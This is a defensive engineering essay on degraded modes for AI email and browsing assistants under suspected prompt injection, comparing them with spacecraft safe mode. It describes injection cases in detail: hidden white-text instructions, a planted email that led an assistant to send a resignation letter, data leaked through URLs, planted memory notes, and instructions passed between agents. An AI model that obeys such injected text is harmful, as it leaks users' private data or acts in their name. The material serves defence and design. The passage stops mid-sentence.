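# Designing Degraded Modes for AI Services Under Suspected Attack

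## Degraded modes and what fail-safe engineering teaches

A degraded mode is a planned state in which a service keeps running with some capabilities removed. Engineers have long built such modes into spacecraft and other machines that cannot simply stop when something goes wrong. Operators of AI services need them because they often suspect an attack well before they can confirm one, and they have to decide what the service should do in the meantime.

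Suppose an AI assistant can read its user's email, browse the web and send messages. An office manager asks it to look up a supplier's new delivery terms and email a summary to the team. The assistant opens a page on the supplier's website that contains a paragraph in white text on a white background. The paragraph may be a prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in content to make an AI that reads it act against its user. It may instead be padding for search engines or text a web designer forgot to delete. A classifier, a model that sorts content into categories such as harmless or suspicious, estimates a 60% chance of an attack.

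If the assistant carries on and the paragraph is an attack, its next message could contain the manager's private mail. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an internal test in which the company's automated attacker planted an email telling the browsing assistant to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the assistant read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. Criminals have started to use the same idea. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign, analysed by the security firm Barracuda, in which one message carried a lure for the human reader and hidden text for the assistant summarising the inbox. The sample came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score, which helped it past reputation-based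 filters. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

A service that reads millions of pages will meet a great deal of odd but harmless text. If the assistant shuts down each time, it takes search, summaries and drafting away from people who did nothing wrong. Anyone who can put a strange paragraph in front of the assistant can also easily switch it off. The obvious middle course is to let the assistant finish the summary and save it as a draft for the manager to send. The manager has to click once more, but the assistant can't send anything on the hidden paragraph's instructions.

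Better detection would shrink the problem, though probably not remove it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the weakness to how language models work. A database can keep instructions separate from data, but a language model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far, so nothing inside it enforces that boundary. Models have still become much harder to fool. Anthropic lists resistance to prompt injection among the largest gains in its Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios, and a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts on a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These gains should make degraded modes necessary less often, but an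 attacker with a mailing list can make far more than 15 attempts, and many services run on weaker models.

Filtering content before it reaches the model is harder than the white-text example suggests. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), well-developed attacks read like ordinary workplace persuasion, and systems that classify incoming content usually miss them. Detecting such a message amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. One attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked in half of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI responds by limiting what a manipulated assistant can do, and David C likewise recommends fixed, non-AI limits on its actions. A degraded mode tightens those limits while there is particular reason to suspect an attack.

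### The parts of the service and the parties to an attack

The assistant is an agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools. Its model writes text and chooses which tool to use. Its tools search the mailbox, fetch web pages and send messages. A guardrail is a separate check that allows or blocks the model's inputs, outputs or actions. The classifier above and a rule against emailing attachments to strangers are both guardrails. A fallback model, usually less capable, answers when a guardrail blocks the requested model.

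The remaining part, the conversation history, is easy to overlook. It is the running record of requests, replies and fetched content that the service feeds back to the model at each step. The white paragraph stays in that record after the assistant leaves the supplier's website, so the model reads it again at every later step until the service removes it, even if the sending tool is switched off.

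Who is attacking matters as much as which part of the service they reach. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes a prompt injection as coming from a third party, neither the user nor the AI. In a jailbreak, the attacker is typically the user, who prompts the model in a way that gets past its safeguards. With a compromised account, the attacker has the user's password or an open session. With a compromised component, the attacker controls part of the service, such as the server behind a tool.

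These cases call for different help. In an injection, the user is the victim and a good person to ask whether a message should go out. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so asking is pointless. If the account is stolen, asking does harm, because the thief will say yes and the service will record the answer as consent. If the attacker controls the guardrail, the service can't trust the guardrail's reports that all is well. The early signs overlap, so a burst of strange outgoing mail could come from an injection, a stolen password or a broken tool.

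### Ways to fail

Engineers have several terms for what a system does when part of it stops working, and people often use them loosely.

- Fail-safe: a fault leaves the system in a state that does no harm. A train's air brakes need pressure to stay off, so a burst hose stops the train.
- Fail open: actions proceed when the check on them does not work. A magnetic lock on an office door lets go when the power fails, and people can walk out.
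- Fail closed: actions stop when the check on them does not work. A strongroom lock that needs power to open stays shut in a blackout.
- Fail-operational: the system goes on doing its whole job after a fault, generally because it carries spares. An airliner with several flight computers can lose one and fly on.
- Graceful degradation: the system loses some function and keeps the rest. A run-flat tyre still carries the car after a puncture, at lower speed and for a limited distance.

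Fail-safe and fail closed are different. An office door that unlocks in a power cut is safe for people escaping a fire but exposes the laptops inside to theft. The alarmed emergency exit in Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* protects both, because it keeps outsiders out and still lets people inside leave in an emergency. An AI service can also restrict one direction and not the other, for instance by blocking outgoing messages while leaving incoming mail readable.

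A degraded mode is a form of graceful degradation that does not require a failure. The operator gives up a working capability because they suspect an attack.

### Five decisions

A standard security control requires a system to enter a safe mode with certain restrictions when it detects certain conditions. The control's wording, as reproduced in SPARTA, the Aerospace Corporation's catalogue of attacks on spacecraft and defences against them, lets each organisation specify which conditions trigger the safe mode and which capabilities it drops. A service with many users must also decide whom the restrictions cover, what those users are told about them, and when they end.

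| Decision | What it settles | One possible answer for the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities dropped | What the service stops doing | Sending messages and opening new web addresses, since either can carry data out; reading, searching and drafting continue |
| Trigger | The signal or rule that starts the mode | The classifier scores a fetched page above a set level |
| Scope | The requests, sessions, accounts or users that the restriction covers | This conversation only |
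| Notice to users | What people learn about the restriction, and when | A line above the draft explaining that sending is off, with the name of the suspicious page |
| Exit condition | What must be true before the capabilities return | The service has removed the page from the history and the user has checked the draft |

The rows of the table have to be chosen together. A trigger that fires on one page in two hundred is tolerable if it adds one extra click to one conversation, but not if it locks whole accounts. A timer needs no staff to end the restriction, but when it expires after ten minutes, the white paragraph is still in the history. Without a notice, the manager will assume that the team has the summary, so the restriction will have caused a small failure of its own, but a notice also shows a jailbreaker which wording triggered the check.

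### Spacecraft safe mode

Uncrewed spacecraft offer the best-documented example of a degraded mode that machines enter on their own, far from human help. *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, 2019) gives the usual definition of this "safe mode". The craft cuts power to non-essential components and holds an orientation in which it generates more power than it uses, keeps a stable temperature and can receive commands from the ground.

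A spacecraft can enter safe mode when a part fails, a reading leaves its normal range, or it hears nothing from Earth for too long. *Orbiter Puts Itself Into Precautionary Mode*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes safe mode as the programmed precaution for conditions that have no more specific response. It reports that the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter rebooted and that engineers thought a cosmic ray might have caused a false voltage reading lasting nine microseconds. If so, the alarm was a false positive, which in security means a harmless event flagged as an attack. The designers had accepted the risk of false alarms because a spacecraft that waits to confirm a fault may not survive.

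A spacecraft in safe mode first stabilizes its orientation, because a tumbling craft can overheat, freeze or drain its battery. Once the solar panels face the Sun and the heaters have power, it listens for instructions on a low-rate antenna that does not need precise aiming. It also turns off its science instruments. During Juno's 71st close pass of Jupiter, in April 2025, the probe entered safe mode about an hour before its closest approach and again 45 minutes after it. According to JPL's *NASA's Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode*, the computer rebooted, turned off non-essential functions and pointed the antenna at Earth. The instruments stayed off for the rest of the flyby, so the mission lost those observations. The ground team restored the fast data link, ran diagnostics on the flight software and prepared to retrieve the data from before and after the two events.

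The list of what stays on is worth copying because each item either prevents the loss of the craft or lets somebody end the mode. The email assistant would similarly keep sign-in, logs, the notice to the user and the operator's control panel, though these are not the features users like most.

Safe mode is fairly common and usually short. Pujari and colleagues worked from 240 events on 21 interplanetary craft, beginning with Galileo, launched in 1989. They fitted the times with a Weibull distribution, a curve that reliability engineers use for waiting times. It gives the probability that the wait is over by time t as

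F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/θ)^β]

where θ sets the time scale and β the shape. For recoveries the fit gave θ = 59 hours and β = 1.14, which works out to a mean of 56 hours and a 71.5% chance of recovery within 72 hours. A mixture of two such curves fitted the recovery data better and put that chance at 74.5%. In the mixture, about 5% of recoveries form a separate cluster at around nine days, so an operator planning for the average would be caught out now and then.

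The mean gap between events was 245 days. The two averages imply that a craft spends about 1% of its time recovering. The gaps had a shape value of 0.87, and a value below 1 means that the risk of another event is highest just after the last one and then falls. Craft that have just left safe mode may be more fragile, but pooling reliable and unreliable craft in one dataset would produce the same pattern.

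Much of an outage can be spent waiting for people. Pujari and colleagues simulated a proposed Mars orbiter a million times with each model, assuming that controllers made contact every three days and needed twelve hours to restore normal work. At the 99.7th percentile, close to the worst case, the craft was out of action for 3.7% to 3.9% of a six-year mission, or 82 to 85 days. More frequent contact could reduce that time. An AI service that depends on a human reviewer to leave degraded mode will likewise stay in it over a weekend if no reviewer is available.

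Safe mode has its own dangers. Mars Global Surveyor entered it in November 2006 with the wrong orientation to the Sun, which overheated its batteries and ended the mission. Controllers sometimes disable safe mode, as Cassini's did for the engine burn that put the spacecraft into orbit around Saturn. Stopping for safety made no sense then, because missing the burn would have lost most of the mission anyway.

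### Permission as the default

Computer security has its own version of the fail-safe idea, which bears on how to write the list of capabilities. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes fail-safe defaults among its eight design principles: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." The default is no access, and the system identifies the conditions that allow it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

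They argue that designers of any large system will overlook some of the objects that need protecting, and that refusing access is the safer outcome for those. A gap in a list of permissions also comes to light sooner, because a legitimate user is refused and complains, whereas a gap in a list of prohibitions lets access through and may go unnoticed.

Suppose the email assistant's degraded mode switches off a fixed list of tools. Another team later adds a tool for sending calendar invitations, but nobody updates the list. The new tool stays on during a suspected attack, and an invitation can carry stolen text just as an email can. If the designers had instead listed the tools to keep on, the degraded mode would have switched off the new tool by default.

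The principle is somewhat weaker here, however. Saltzer and Schroeder expected wrongful refusals to be noticed quickly because people use the system every day, but a degraded mode may run for only a few hours a year. A missing permission can go unnoticed for months and then block legitimate use during an incident, when staff are busy responding. Permission is still the better default, but the operator has to look for the errors that users would otherwise have reported.

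### Where the analogy stops

Pujari and colleagues could treat the gaps between events as independent draws from one distribution. That simplification fits random faults, such as those caused by cosmic rays, reasonably well, but it is poorly suited to attackers, who can choose when to act. No Starch Press' *The Spacecraft Hacker's Handbook* draws the same contrast between random failures and adversaries who choose targets and adapt. Someone who discovers what sets off the email assistant's trigger can set it off a thousand times in an afternoon, for every customer whose service runs the same check, and an average of 245 days between events would not help predict this.

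An attacker can also study the degraded mode itself. SPARTA's *Subvert Protections via Safe-Mode* (2022) describes an adversary who waits for a spacecraft to enter safe mode, or forces it to. In that mode, many spacecraft accept emergency command sets, relax their checks on the size and timing of commands, and send less data back to Earth, so hostile commands can pass for repair work. The recommended defences include keeping authentication, encryption and security logs running throughout, and checking whether an adversary could deliberately trigger each automatic response and benefit from it. An email assistant that skipped its slower guardrails in degraded mode to save capacity would fail that test.

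SPARTA also has a separate "cyber-safe mode" for attacks, in which the spacecraft runs from a verified copy of its software that ordinary commands cannot alter. The advice on safe modes includes avoiding outward changes that would reveal the mode to an enemy. An AI service can follow this only in part, because its users need to know that their messages are not going out.

The other difference may be harder to engineer around. A spacecraft that turns its panels to the Sun usually loses only observations, but many AI services have no state that is safe for everyone, because refusing can itself do harm. A robotaxi that stops in the road is the clearest example. Saltzer and Schroeder had already counted denial of use as a security violation, alongside theft and alteration of information. They also noted that when someone's access to a file is revoked while they are using it, letting them finish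 may be unacceptable, but cutting them off at once may cause severe disruption.

For the office manager, an unsent summary is a nuisance. Another customer of the same assistant may be writing to a carer about a changed dose of medicine, and leaving that message unsent overnight could be the worst outcome for them. The operator could still allow messages to addresses the user has written to before. That would get the message to the carer, but it would also have let through the resignation letter in OpenAI's demonstration if the user had ever written to the chief executive.

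## Ranking capabilities by what an attacker could do with them

An operator deciding what to switch off needs a list of every call the assistant's tools accept, including calls the assistant has never made. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) assumes that an agent may propose any call it can express, whether because of an attack, a model error or the ordinary pursuit of its task. An operator who only suspects an attack can't tell those causes apart, so the ranking shouldn't depend on them.

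The assistant's login is a poor substitute for the list of capabilities, because a mailbox password usually allows deleting, forwarding and changing settings as well as reading. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not show which actions anyone has authorised.

Memory writes and calls to other agents are easy to leave out of the ranking. Many assistants save notes about their users between conversations. If the white paragraph on the supplier's page gets the assistant to save its instruction as a note, the instruction can come back next week, even after the service has cleared the page from the history. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe persistent memory in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* as a way for compromised information to pass between sessions. Calls to other agents matter because those agents have their own tools. Switching off the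 assistant's mail tool achieves little if the assistant can still ask a travel-booking agent to write to a hotel.

### Four questions for each capability

For each entry, the operator asks what harm the capability allows, whether that harm is reversible, whether an attack needs the capability, and what users lose without it. The table lists the answers for the email assistant, assuming the attacker is trying to steal private mail.

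| Capability | Harm it allows | Can anyone undo it? | Role in stealing mail | What users lose without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and searching mail | Puts private text in front of the model | Yes, until the text leaves | Supplies the text | Nearly everything |
| Opening a new web address | Brings in hidden instructions; the address can carry data out | No | Way in and way out | Current information |
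| Sending a message | Leaks data or impersonates the user | No | Way out | One click, if drafts still work |
| Sending an invitation or editing a shared file | Much the same as sending | Rarely in time | Way out | Some convenience |
| Adding a forwarding rule | Passes future mail to a stranger | Only for mail not yet forwarded | Delayed way out | Very little |
| Deleting or moving mail | Hides a warning or an invoice | Usually, if somebody notices | Can conceal the theft | Tidying |
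| Writing to memory | Plants an instruction for later conversations | Yes, if somebody finds the note | Can restart the attack later | Remembered preferences |
| Calling another agent | Whatever that agent's tools allow | Depends on the agent | Possible way out | Delegated tasks |
| Saving a draft | Puts altered text in front of the user | Yes, until the user sends it | Way out only if the user sends it | Writing help |

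Whether anyone can undo a harm depends partly on whether anyone notices it. A mail service may keep deleted messages for a month, but that only helps a user who notices the loss within that time. Syed and colleagues rate agent failures on how far the harm spreads, whether it is reversible, how much the agent was doing unsupervised, and how easily someone could detect the failure before it did harm. They present the ratings as judgements rather than measured scores, and an operator probably can't do better.

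It is harder to determine what an attack needs, because attacks combine capabilities. Lecture slides from UT Austin reduce every such attack to an untrusted source paired with a dangerous "sink", a tool that can change or disclose something. In their real-life example, EchoLeak, one email made Microsoft Copilot leak files. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) examines a case from the security firm Snyk in which an agent had one tool for fetching web pages and another for converting files to plain text. Hidden instructions on a page led the agent to read a local file with the converter and send the contents out through the web tool. Each action looked valid by itself, so both tools would have passed if they had been scored one at a time.

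It helps to write down each attack as a path, meaning the set of capabilities it uses. A degraded mode stops an attack if it removes at least one capability on its path. Given paths P₁ to Pₖ and the harm u(c) to users from losing capability c, the operator wants a set of removals R that includes at least one capability from every path and has the smallest total u(c). Computer scientists call this a minimum-weight hitting set. Adding the harms is only an approximation, since someone who can't send messages will hardly miss invitations, but it is good enough for ranking.

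An attacker can steal mail by combining the ability to read it with any capability that can send data out, such as sending email, opening a web address, issuing an invitation, or the others in the table. Removing the ability to read mail blocks all of these combinations but leaves an email assistant able to do very little. Removing the outbound capabilities takes more work but preserves search, summaries and drafts. Every one of them has to be removed, because an attacker who finds sending, browsing and invitations disabled will try a forwarding rule.

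Some capabilities can stay on in a narrower form. OpenAI's Safe Url, for example, checks whether an outgoing web request contains information from the conversation. If it does, Safe Url either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. Users lose less this way than if web requests were turned off, but protection against leaks then depends on how well the check detects them and how carefully users read the confirmation.

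### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is a large commercial example of closing the ways out while leaving the rest running. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for business, education and healthcare plans, and an update of 4 June extended it to personal accounts and small-business ones. The intended users were people such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and the announcement calls the mode unnecessary for most others. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the product's help page, lists these restrictions:

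- Web browsing works only on cached pages, and search results may be missing or out of date.
- ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary replies or fetch them from the web.
- Deep research, which compiles reports from many web sources, is off.
- Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites, is off.
- Users cannot give network access to code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its workspace for documents and code.
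- ChatGPT cannot download files for data analysis.

Memory, file uploads and conversation sharing work as before. Users can still generate images and ask questions about files they upload themselves. Network access for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does not change.

Browsing is limited because an assistant can leak data just by requesting a page. A browser has to send the site the address it wants, and OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that websites commonly log those addresses. A manipulated assistant could add a line of private mail to the end of an address on the attacker's site, and the attacker would find it in the log. Fetching an image can leak data in the same way. With cached pages, according to OpenAI, "no live network requests leave OpenAI's controlled network." The office manager could still read the supplier's delivery terms, though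 they might be a week out of date.

Lockdown Mode interrupts only the last stage of a theft, when the data would leave, so injected text can still reach ChatGPT. The cached copy of the supplier's page contains the same white paragraph as the live one, and an uploaded file can contain one too. OpenAI acknowledges that such text can still affect ChatGPT's behaviour or make an answer wrong.

The software developer Simon Willison named the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Willison (2026) approves of Lockdown Mode because it removes the last of these, which an assistant can most easily do without, and because it relies on fixed mechanisms rather than an AI's judgment. He also concludes that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined data thief.

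OpenAI does not guarantee that data cannot leave, and names connected apps, "unforeseen combinations of capabilities" and new techniques as remaining risks. In company-managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode does not switch off every app, and administrators choose which apps and actions stay available. On its help page, OpenAI ranks those choices partly by who could see the result, and advises against letting an app write anything if the administrator can't confirm that the effect is hidden from an attacker. The email assistant's designers could borrow that test, which would allow a draft in the manager's own mailbox but rule out a comment in a document shared with the supplier.

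The rules for personal accounts seem to have changed since the summer. In June, Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reported that the mode allowed connectors to use synced data but blocked live connector access and all connector writes. By early December, the help page had a looser rule, under which the mode blocks live access and write actions when they conflict with its security protections. In November, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that Check Point, a security firm, had found a way around the mode through another ChatGPT feature, which OpenAI then patched.

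Lockdown Mode is not a complete degraded mode in the sense used here, because suspicion of an attack does not trigger it. A user has to switch it on in the settings, or an administrator has to assign it to a group. Someone who expects trouble can therefore block the ways data could leak before opening a doubtful file, whereas an automatic trigger that fires after the model has read the content may come too late to stop the first leak. But most users will never turn the mode on, and those who do can turn it off for a single chat. Memory also stays on throughout, so injected instructions on a page could in principle make the model save a note that reappears in a chat without the restrictions.

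### Separating untrusted text from actions

Removing tools protects the user but loses the functions they provided. A more selective approach keeps the tools working but prevents a suspicious page from directing them. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) say that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be "*impossible* for that input to trigger any consequential actions", meaning actions with harmful side effects on the system or its surroundings. They describe six design patterns that follow this principle, each of which prevents the agent from doing arbitrary tasks.

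One of them, plan-then-execute, would handle the office manager's request like this:

1. The manager asks the assistant to look up the supplier's delivery terms and email a summary to the team.
2. Before it opens anything, the model writes a plan: fetch the supplier's page, summarise it, send the summary to the team's address.
3. Ordinary software carries out the plan and refuses any call that is not in it.
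4. The model reads the page and writes the summary, but can no longer change the steps.

A paragraph hidden in an email as white text can't add a mailbox search or a new recipient to the assistant's plan, but it can still change what the summary says. The danger grows when the plan already involves both reading private mail and writing to an outside recipient. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a user replying to an attacker's email, where hidden text could get the assistant to look up something confidential and encode it in the reply.

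Fixing the plan before reading untrusted content works poorly for tasks whose steps depend on what the assistant finds. No one can plan the steps for "Register us with the supplier, following the instructions on their site" without reading the site. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes the same problem in agents that operate a computer screen, where the planning model cannot choose the steps for some tasks without seeing the untrusted content.

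The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses two language models so that the one with tools never reads the page:

1. A privileged model, which has the tools, receives the manager's request and asks for the supplier's page.
2. Ordinary software, called the orchestrator, fetches the page and stores it under a label without showing it to the privileged model.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the page and writes a summary. The orchestrator stores that under another label.
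4. The privileged model gives the order to send the labelled summary to the team, still without having read it.
5. The orchestrator inserts the actual text as the message goes out.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses the pattern formally and finds that an injection cannot add calls and can only make an answer wrong. But a wrong answer can still leak private data. In one of the paper's examples, the quarantined model has access to private notes and copies them into a reply that the plan was already going to send. The quarantined model should therefore see the supplier's page but none of the manager's mail. *L3M* (2026) restricts the output further by having a reader answer a single question about a bug report. Software converts the reply to yes, no or unclear, so a hijacked reader can only change which of the three words comes back. This works well for sorting mail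 but can't be used to summarise it.

It is less clear how much these patterns reduce an assistant's usefulness. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expected that an email assistant would lose little in most uses, because the choice of actions rarely needs to depend on untrusted text. Measurements on broader sets of tasks show larger losses. Much of the testing involves CaMeL, a system in which the privileged model writes its plan as a computer program and software tracks where each piece of data came from. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, messaging, travel and banking tasks. The unprotected agent completed 61.9% of tasks, and 41.5% of attacks on it succeeded. With CaMeL, all the attacks failed, but the agent completed 30.9% of tasks. Hu and colleagues had cut the number of retries to save computing time,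 but they put the originally reported completion rate at only about 35%.

Complete separation can be worse still. The same team tested a pair of agents on software repair tasks. When the reader could pass nothing to the agent that edited the code, the pair fixed no bugs, while an unprotected agent fixed 61.2%. The team's own design, which let the reader pass hints of up to 100 characters, fixed 62.5%. An attacker who knew how the design worked succeeded in 4.7% of runs. With 200-character hints, the design also matched the unprotected agent's overall score on AgentDojo, although success on the messaging tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%.

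*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves its usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The paper's own agent, with its checks always on, was about as useful as CaMeL without checks and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The loss of usefulness therefore depends a good deal on the system's design, not only on whether it uses checks. The loss also seems to shrink as models improve, so it may be smaller with current models than with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is well behind them.

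Losing half the tasks is a serious drawback in a permanent design but may be acceptable for a single suspicious conversation. An operator could keep a plan-then-execute version of the assistant ready and move the conversation to it when the classifier fires. The new session should begin with the manager's original request and none of the fetched text, because a model that has already read the white paragraph can't be trusted to write the plan.

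Calls to other agents can undo the separation between instructions and data. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The agent that read the database and the agent that coordinated the job both followed their plans. But the coordinator passed the summary on as part of a request, and the notification agent treated it as an instruction from its user and emailed the data to an outside address. A version that sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels cut successful attacks on the team's benchmark to 0.0%, from 0.2% with each agent protected individually and 12.9% with no protection. The 0.2% rate is reassuring for everyday attacks, but less so for an attack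 aimed at the handover between agents. Until an operator has separate channels, switching off calls to other agents is the safer choice in a degraded mode.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Many teams will want a quicker test than a full inventory. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers one. Within a single session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
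- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Meta applies the rule to an imaginary Email-Bot that an attacker tries to turn against its user with a spam message. The bot could drop A by reading mail only from trusted senders, or drop B by working without real data. It could drop C by writing only to trusted recipients, or by sending a draft only after a person has checked it.

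The rule also allows an agent to change configuration during a session, which is close to what a degraded mode does. In Meta's example, an agent browses the internet without private data, then permanently loses external communication before it accesses internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because the untrusted text stays in the session. By the time the email assistant's classifier fires, the assistant has usually read both the strange page and some private mail, so C is the only property that can be removed without starting a new session.

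Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because it covers attacks that delete or change things, which the lethal trifecta leaves out. Willison later added an objection that Meta's diagram marks the combination of A and C as safe. An agent with no private data can still do damage on a stranger's instructions, for instance by posting abuse or placing orders. Willison saw no way to add an exception without losing the rule's simplicity.

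Trusted recipients raise a related problem, as with the resignation letter. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that limiting mail to the user's own organisation prevents leaks but does not stop a message asking a colleague to approve something dangerous. It is also unclear whether C covers the agent's own memory. Saving a note doesn't change any outside system, but the note can influence what the agent does later, so it makes sense for an operator to count it under C.

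Meta concedes that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example when a user approves a warning without reading it. It also concedes that the rule fits poorly with background tasks where nobody is there to give approval. The rule is more useful for quickly spotting dangerous designs than for certifying that a design is safe.

### Limits in code and instructions to be careful

An operator can restrict the assistant either by telling the model that it may be under attack and must not send anything, or by having the server refuse every send request, whatever the model writes. The instruction is easier to set up and more flexible, because the model can treat an urgent message to a carer differently from a doubtful one to a stranger. But the model makes that judgment after reading the attacker's text, which could influence it.

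Warnings do help. When Hu and colleagues added a short reminder that hints were untrusted background and not commands, the agent resisted attacks better, particularly when the reminder was combined with a detector. But a warning puts no known limit on what happens when it fails. Willison summarises a 2025 study in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which were originally reported to have near-zero attack success rates. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and participants in a 500-person contest defeated all 12. Newer models resist attacks better, but OpenAI said in December 2025, in a post quoted by Fortune (2025), that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that defences inside the model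 are unlikely to be dependable against powerful adversaries.

Code can fail too. Garby and colleagues found a leak in how CaMeL tracks secrets. If a program changes a flag only when an account balance is low, a high balance leaves the flag untouched, so CaMeL never marks it as secret. Yet the unchanged flag reveals that the balance is high. Check Point's bypass of Lockdown Mode also relied on a gap in code. But engineers can find such a gap, close it for everyone and test that it stays closed. Garby and colleagues also had a computer check a proof that their own tracking has no such leaks, under stated assumptions, which nobody can do for a sentence asking a model to be careful.

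It makes sense to enforce the restriction in code and to tell the model about it. If an assistant isn't told that its sending tool is off, it may tell the manager that the message was sent.

### Four levels for the email assistant

The inventory leads to four levels for the email assistant, each removing more capabilities than the one before. Software outside the model enforces all of them.

| Level | What still works | What it stops | What it leaves |
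|---|---|---|---|
| 0: full service | Everything, under the normal guardrails | Attacks that the guardrails catch | Theft of mail, impersonation, deletion, planted memories and false answers |
| 1: nothing leaves the account | Reading mail and cached pages, drafting, sorting and deleting mail, saving memories | Theft of mail through the assistant; messages in the user's name | Deleted or hidden mail, planted memories, altered drafts and false answers |
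| 2: read-only | Reading mail and cached pages, answering questions in the chat | Deletion, planted memories and altered drafts in the mailbox | False answers that the user believes and acts on |
| 3: AI off | Fixed answers or a person; the ordinary mailbox | Any injection or jailbreak aimed at the assistant's model | Stolen passwords, emails that deceive people, and the loss of the assistant itself |

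Level 1 is the natural response to the white paragraph. The manager gets a summary as a draft and sends it from the ordinary mailbox. To ensure that nothing leaves, the level blocks invitations, forwarding rules, edits to shared files and calls to other agents, as well as sending. The chat window should show web addresses as plain text and load no remote images, because a link the assistant writes can carry data out when the user clicks it.

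Memory writes are a borderline case. They stay on at Level 1 because saving a note sends nothing out, but the note may outlast the restriction, and users would hardly miss the feature for an afternoon. The service could hold new notes until someone checks them, or move memory writes to Level 2.

Level 2 is appropriate when there are signs that the attacker wants to damage or hide something, such as a hidden instruction to delete security alerts. A false answer can still do serious harm at this level. If the injected page gets the assistant to report new bank details for the supplier, the manager may pay the wrong account even though the assistant used no tools. Showing the original passage next to the answer would help only users who look at it.

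At Level 3 no model reads the mail, so instructions hidden in it can't influence one. The user can still open the mailbox and write to people directly, so urgent messages can still be sent, and a support worker can help with the rest. Switching to a fallback model is separate from these levels because it changes which model reads the page but leaves the tools unchanged.

The levels work best against injections. A jailbreaker loses the tools at Levels 1 and 2 but can keep trying to extract forbidden text until Level 3. A thief with the user's password can ignore the assistant and send mail from the ordinary mailbox, so the operator has to end the stolen account's sessions and reset its password. If the attacker controls the server behind a tool, data may leak even at Level 2, because the attacker can see every search the assistant sends to that server. The operator then has to disconnect that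 tool, whatever the level. How much suspicion should trigger each level depends on how much the level disrupts users' work compared with the harm it prevents.

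## Setting how much suspicion triggers each restriction

Two kinds of trigger can move the assistant to a stricter level. An exposure trigger fires when the assistant reads content that an outsider could have written, such as a web page or a stranger's email, even if nothing about it looks wrong. A detection trigger fires when a check finds signs of an attack, as the classifier did with the white paragraph on the supplier's page.

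### Exposure and detection

An exposure trigger depends on which pages and emails the service has fetched, so nothing has to judge their content. Ordinary code can apply the restriction before the model reads them, and clever wording can't prevent that. The trigger also works against new attacks. Meta's example agent follows a rule of this kind and loses external communication after browsing the open web.

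A trigger based on exposure to outside content fires too often. An email assistant spends most of its time reading other people's messages, so if each one switches off sending, the assistant will usually be in degraded mode. The operator can exempt regular correspondents, but attackers sometimes break into their mailboxes. The trigger also does little against a jailbreak or a stolen password, since neither needs outside content.

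Detection triggers fire less often, which makes harsher restrictions practical, and they can detect jailbreaks and unusual account activity as well as injections. But an attacker can rewrite a message until the detector passes it, and the detector often flags text only after the model has read it.

Exposure to untrusted data and detection of suspected attacks are easy to combine, because both are evidence about the probability that a session is under attack. An operator can use that probability to set the level of restriction. Anthropic's developer documentation recommends telling Claude that everything returned by tools, documents and searches is untrusted data, whatever it looks like. For agents that operate a computer screen, the company also runs classifiers on the screenshots and steers Claude to ask the user before acting when they flag a suspected injection.

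### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability that the session is under attack and L the loss the attack would cause at full service. Level k leaves a share rₖ of that loss and costs users Cₖ in lost work per session. The expected cost of running the session at level k is

p·rₖ·L + Cₖ

and the operator should choose the level that makes this smallest. Moving up from level k to level k+1 adds Cₖ₊₁ − Cₖ in lost work and takes away p·(rₖ − rₖ₊₁)·L in expected loss. The move therefore pays when

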